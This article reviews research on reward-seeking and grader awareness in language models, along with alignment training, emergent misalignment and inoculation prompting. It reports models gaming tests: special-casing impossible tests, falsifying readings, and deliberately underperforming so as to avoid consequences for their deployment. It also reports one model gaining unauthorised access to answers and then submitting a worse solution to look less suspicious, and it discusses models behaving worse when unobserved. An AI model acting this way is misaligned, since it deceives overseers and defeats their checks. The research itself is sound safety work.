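The smaller increase in Kimi K2.5 fits the impression Redwood's researchers had that it took longer to learn to seek reward and reasoned about reward less openly. But the increase could also be smaller because the documents described graders and executives at OpenAI, which a model from another company may have less reason to connect with its own training.

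The models hacked differently after they read the documents. Højmark and colleagues gave them coding problems that included one test no honest program could pass. Having read the documents, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original model. It still got the impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original, usually by writing a special case into its program. If it had learned only to edit test files, it should have passed less often once it stopped editing them. One would expect a model with a broader drive to find another way to pass, as this one did.

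### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published with its new models in 2026. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted its work to match. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

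These models wrote down their reasoning, but others may think about graders without writing about them. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. That is far below what we would expect if the model thought about graders in every episode, but the monitoring could miss cases, and a drive can operate through habits that don't require the model to think about the grader each time.

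The findings for Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing change over time. Its internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to hack, and this difference grew during training, as did its unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which suggests that it was using the representation to earn reward. But suppressing the representation could have damaged other abilities, and a model might represent its grader to understand what the task requires. Researchers would learn more by changing what Fable 5 believes its grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and repeating the test at several points in training.

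## Can later alignment training restore the intended drive?

Once a model can solve hard problems, developers usually train it further to be honest, follow their rules and refuse harmful requests. This alignment training can change behaviour greatly. On one test, o3's late capabilities checkpoint falsified readings in 95.2% of samples, while the version OpenAI released did so in 0.7%. A fall like this could mean that training removed a bad drive, that another drive now outweighs it, or that the bad drive now operates only in certain contexts. Experiments have produced several clear examples of misbehaviour confined to certain contexts, but no clear example of a drive being removed.

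### How a reward-seeker can pass alignment training

Suppose developers discover that the coding model writes special cases to pass faulty tests. They train it on tasks with such tests, using a new grader that rewards a correct program and a warning about the test. A model that wants to serve the user writes the warning because the user would want it, while a reward-seeker that understands the new grader writes it to score well. Training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the warning, so the reward-seeker becomes more honest about tests and more inclined to think about graders.

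Developers can usually weaken a proxy drive by adding training tasks on which acting on that drive reduces reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a reward-seeker, because its behaviour changes when the grader does.

In the mixture model, the intended drive can even lose ground. Suppose alignment training starts with weights of 0.6 for pleasing the grader, 0.2 for serving the user and 0.2 for finishing tasks at any cost. Pleasing the grader and serving the user both lead to honest behaviour and earn 1, while finishing at any cost earns 0. By the time the drive to finish at any cost has fallen to 1%, pleasing the grader has risen to about 90% and serving the user has fallen to about 9%. Every measure of honesty would have improved, yet the model would act for the user's sake less than half as often as before. (Under the replicator equation, which keeps tied drives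 at their starting ratio, serving the user would rise to about 25%.)

A reward-seeking model that misjudges the grader will sometimes misbehave during alignment training and lose reward, but this correction may not change its drive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI suggest that it may be easier for a model to adjust its expectations about what a task rewards than to start reasoning from the intended motives. For example, it might learn that an obviously wrong test is there to check its honesty. It would then be honest about wrong tests, but would have no new reason to admit that it had skipped half of a long document.

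### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that the model predicts its grader well, which it may not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model could correctly recognise an alignment evaluation, then wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A model that doesn't want to cause harm doesn't need to guess what the grader rewards, so it may produce the rewarded behaviour more reliably.

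Even a small difference in reliability would favour the intended drive if that difference lasted. Suppose a model has only two drives, and during alignment training serving the user earns 0.99 and pleasing the grader earns 0.95. The mixture model predicts that serving the user will reach 50% after about 170 units of time if it starts at 10%, and after about 1,350 if it starts at 1%.

But alignment training also teaches the model about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce such mistakes. If the gap of 0.04 halved every 50 units, serving the user would rise from 10% and level off at only about 18%. Alignment training should therefore work best when the model finds the grader hard to predict but acting on the intended drive reliably satisfies the grader.

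Some misbehaviour may also come from false beliefs about what the developers want. In some transcripts, o3's late checkpoint eventually concludes that the developers were really asking for the misaligned action. If a model like this does want to help, alignment training only has to correct that belief.

The intended drive may have other advantages too. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, note that developers can make it very salient to the model, for instance by writing a specification of how it should behave. They also doubt that training will continue until behaviour is optimal, so drives that earn slightly less than the maximum reward could survive. Developers can finish training with high-quality examples of good behaviour for the model to imitate, which can introduce behaviour the model would never have tried on its own. However, an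 honest answer in such an example is still consistent with more than one motive.

### o3 before and after safety training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3's late capabilities checkpoint with the released model on three tests. The training between the two versions included alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
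|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Falsified readings | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the falsified-readings test, misconduct and written reasoning about graders both nearly disappeared. OpenAI's researchers say the model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. They are still working on ways to tell the two possibilities apart.

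Misconduct could have fallen without a change in the model's motive. When the late checkpoint learned from invented documents that graders reward honesty, it broke far fewer promises, even though it hadn't been rewarded for keeping them. Alignment training could likewise have taught the model that graders reward honest record-keeping. Researchers could test this by changing what the released model believes about its grader, but Højmark and colleagues tested only checkpoints from before safety training.

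The fall in metagaming is also ambiguous. A model may stop reasoning about the grader because the grader's approval no longer motivates it, or because it has already learned what to do on this kind of task. An experienced driver slows down near a speed camera without thinking about fines, but might still speed on a road without cameras.

Metagaming hardly changed on the impossible coding task. The model could have behaved better or worse while thinking about its grader as much as before, and we can't tell which without the rates of misconduct.

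In the test of deliberate underperformance, the released model metagamed more than twice as often as the late checkpoint and underperformed about six times as often. According to the researchers, it seems to have underperformed at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment or capabilities, and the behaviour persisted when they varied the test in many ways. That looks more like a drive to avoid those consequences than a drive to score well. Whatever its effect on reward-seeking, alignment training did not leave the intended drive as the only one affecting the model's behaviour.

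In ordinary use, models seldom write about graders. OpenAI's researchers confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.01% of recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. The samples came from different models, and the researchers read only what an automated filter selected, so they may have missed cases. The low rates are consistent with a drive that acts only in situations resembling training or testing, but also with one that works mostly through habit.

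If good behaviour depends on a belief about oversight, it could fail in predictable situations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a customer with strict rules about keeping data. A model working for that customer might conclude that nobody is likely to log or review its actions, and so behave worse.

### Training against scheming

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues, is more directly relevant to whether reward-seeking limits what alignment training can do. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Schoen and colleagues tried to make models less deceptive through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during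 training.

We would expect this if the more aware model had learned mainly what the graders wanted in the training situations. Similarly, in the experiment with year labels, each round of training fixed the year it covered but not later years. But Højmark and colleagues call the support preliminary, and a model that is more aware of its graders may differ in other ways. For example, it may have had more reinforcement learning, and so have habits that are harder to change. A cleaner test would give two copies of one model different beliefs about the graders, then give both the same alignment training.

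### Misalignment that spreads from reward hacking

Later training may have to undo more than reward-seeking. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. This broad misbehaviour from narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that became misaligned after learning to hack rewards in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline at Anthropic. They then applied ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts and a reward model based on people's ratings. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the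 original effect remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The 70% is a share of the earlier effect, not the share of attempts in which the model misbehaved. It is still strong evidence that the safety training confined the misbehaviour rather than removing it. The safety prompts looked like chat, and the training worked on chat but had much less effect on agentic tasks, which the prompts hardly resembled.

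This misalignment also went beyond reward-seeking, since a model driven only by reward would have no reason to misbehave where doing so earned none. Heavy reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the o3 run, they found no such misbehaviour, and no sign of the villainous persona that other researchers have found in emergently misaligned models. This may be because successful hacks were rare in that run.

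### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the damage during the original training. Developers add an instruction that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable, such as telling the model it may pass the tests by any means. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

If the user has said that any way of passing is fine, a model that follows instructions can special-case a faulty test and earn full reward. Redwood Research notes that this method, inoculation prompting, can bring aligned motives close to the maximum possible fitness. A reward-seeking model earns just as much, however, so inoculation can protect an intended drive that is already strong but gives it no advantage over a stronger reward-seeking drive.

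MacDiarmid and colleagues have a different explanation. Pretraining text that describes cheating often describes other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat may become worse in general. Inoculation prompting breaks this association by telling the model that the hack is permitted. In their experiments, it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

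The reduction is large, but it was measured without the inoculation prompt. The result shows how the models behave when the hack has not been explicitly permitted, and gives little evidence of what they would do if a user's prompt resembled the training instruction.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested models for this kind of misbehaviour with and without cues from their training. They used supervised fine-tuning and asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

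In one experiment, the training data mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the plain questions were misaligned. But when the prompt included an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which made it look like a coding task, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even with only 20% insecure code in the mix. These answers were as broadly harmful as in ordinary emergent misalignment, so the cue determined when the model misbehaved but did not limit the kinds of harm.

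Another mixture was all recipes, with poison only in the fish dishes. A GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Mixed training favours behaviour that varies with context. Misbehaving only in contexts involving code or fish fits both the harmful and the helpful examples, while misbehaving everywhere fits only the harmful ones.

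The results were much better when alignment training came afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten of the 2,400 sampled from three training runs. This was about ten times the rate without the cue. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

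Of these results, this one comes closest to removing a bad disposition. The conversations contained no insecure code to correct, yet they nearly eliminated misbehaviour even when the prompt looked like code. But a low rate could also mean that good behaviour outweighed the old disposition without removing it. Researchers could check by training the model on a little more insecure code and seeing whether the misbehaviour returned faster than it had first appeared. Political opinions that later training had reversed were comparatively easy to bring back by retraining.

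Inoculation prompts themselves became cues for the unwanted behavior. In one experiment, models were trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, most of these models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt, nearly all answers made that claim. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the claim back in many cases, although the rates varied greatly between training runs.

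Models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers when the test prompt asked only for a truth-seeking or honest assistant. Developers could not easily have guessed that such a prompt would trigger misalignment. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Training on the model's own outputs and including written reasoning, both features of real reinforcement learning, weakened the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to the eight questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, related prompts no longer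 had any effect. In a similar experiment, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned replies 18.4% of the time after training on another model's answers, but only 3.1% of the time after training on answers that came with written reasoning.

The reasoning may help because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer, such as a user's request for one. But it can't account for the whole improvement, because the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the markers around it.

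Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so they can't say how often inoculated production models have hidden cues. They also did not study reward-seeking directly, because their models acquired harmful dispositions from examples, without a grader. A reward-seeking drive might be harder to confine than these dispositions, because it can help on any task that has a grader. It might also be easier to overlook, because the cue that triggers it could simply be the model's belief that a particular kind of work will be scored.

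### Giving the pressure somewhere safer to go

Developers can test a model after alignment training and try again if they find a problem. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a double bind for misaligned drives, since behavior that earns reward in training may look bad in a test. This works only while the tests stay separate from training. If developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, they may give it a new drive to behave well in tests.

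According to Redwood Research, if training keeps producing misaligned models, developers can deploy a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Training against the warning signs is tempting but may only hide the problem. For instance, a reward-seeker that has lost reward in honest tests might learn to stop believing the developers' offers.

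Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes planning for imperfect rewards by giving the model a relatively safe motive for exploiting them. The aim is for flawed rewards to strengthen that motive and not something worse, such as a drive to deceive, much as a dam's spillway lets floodwater escape without damaging the structure. The model would then have both the intended drive and the one developers had chosen as a spillway. Developers would still need to know which drive the flawed rewards had strengthened, and a more dangerous one could earn exactly the same score.
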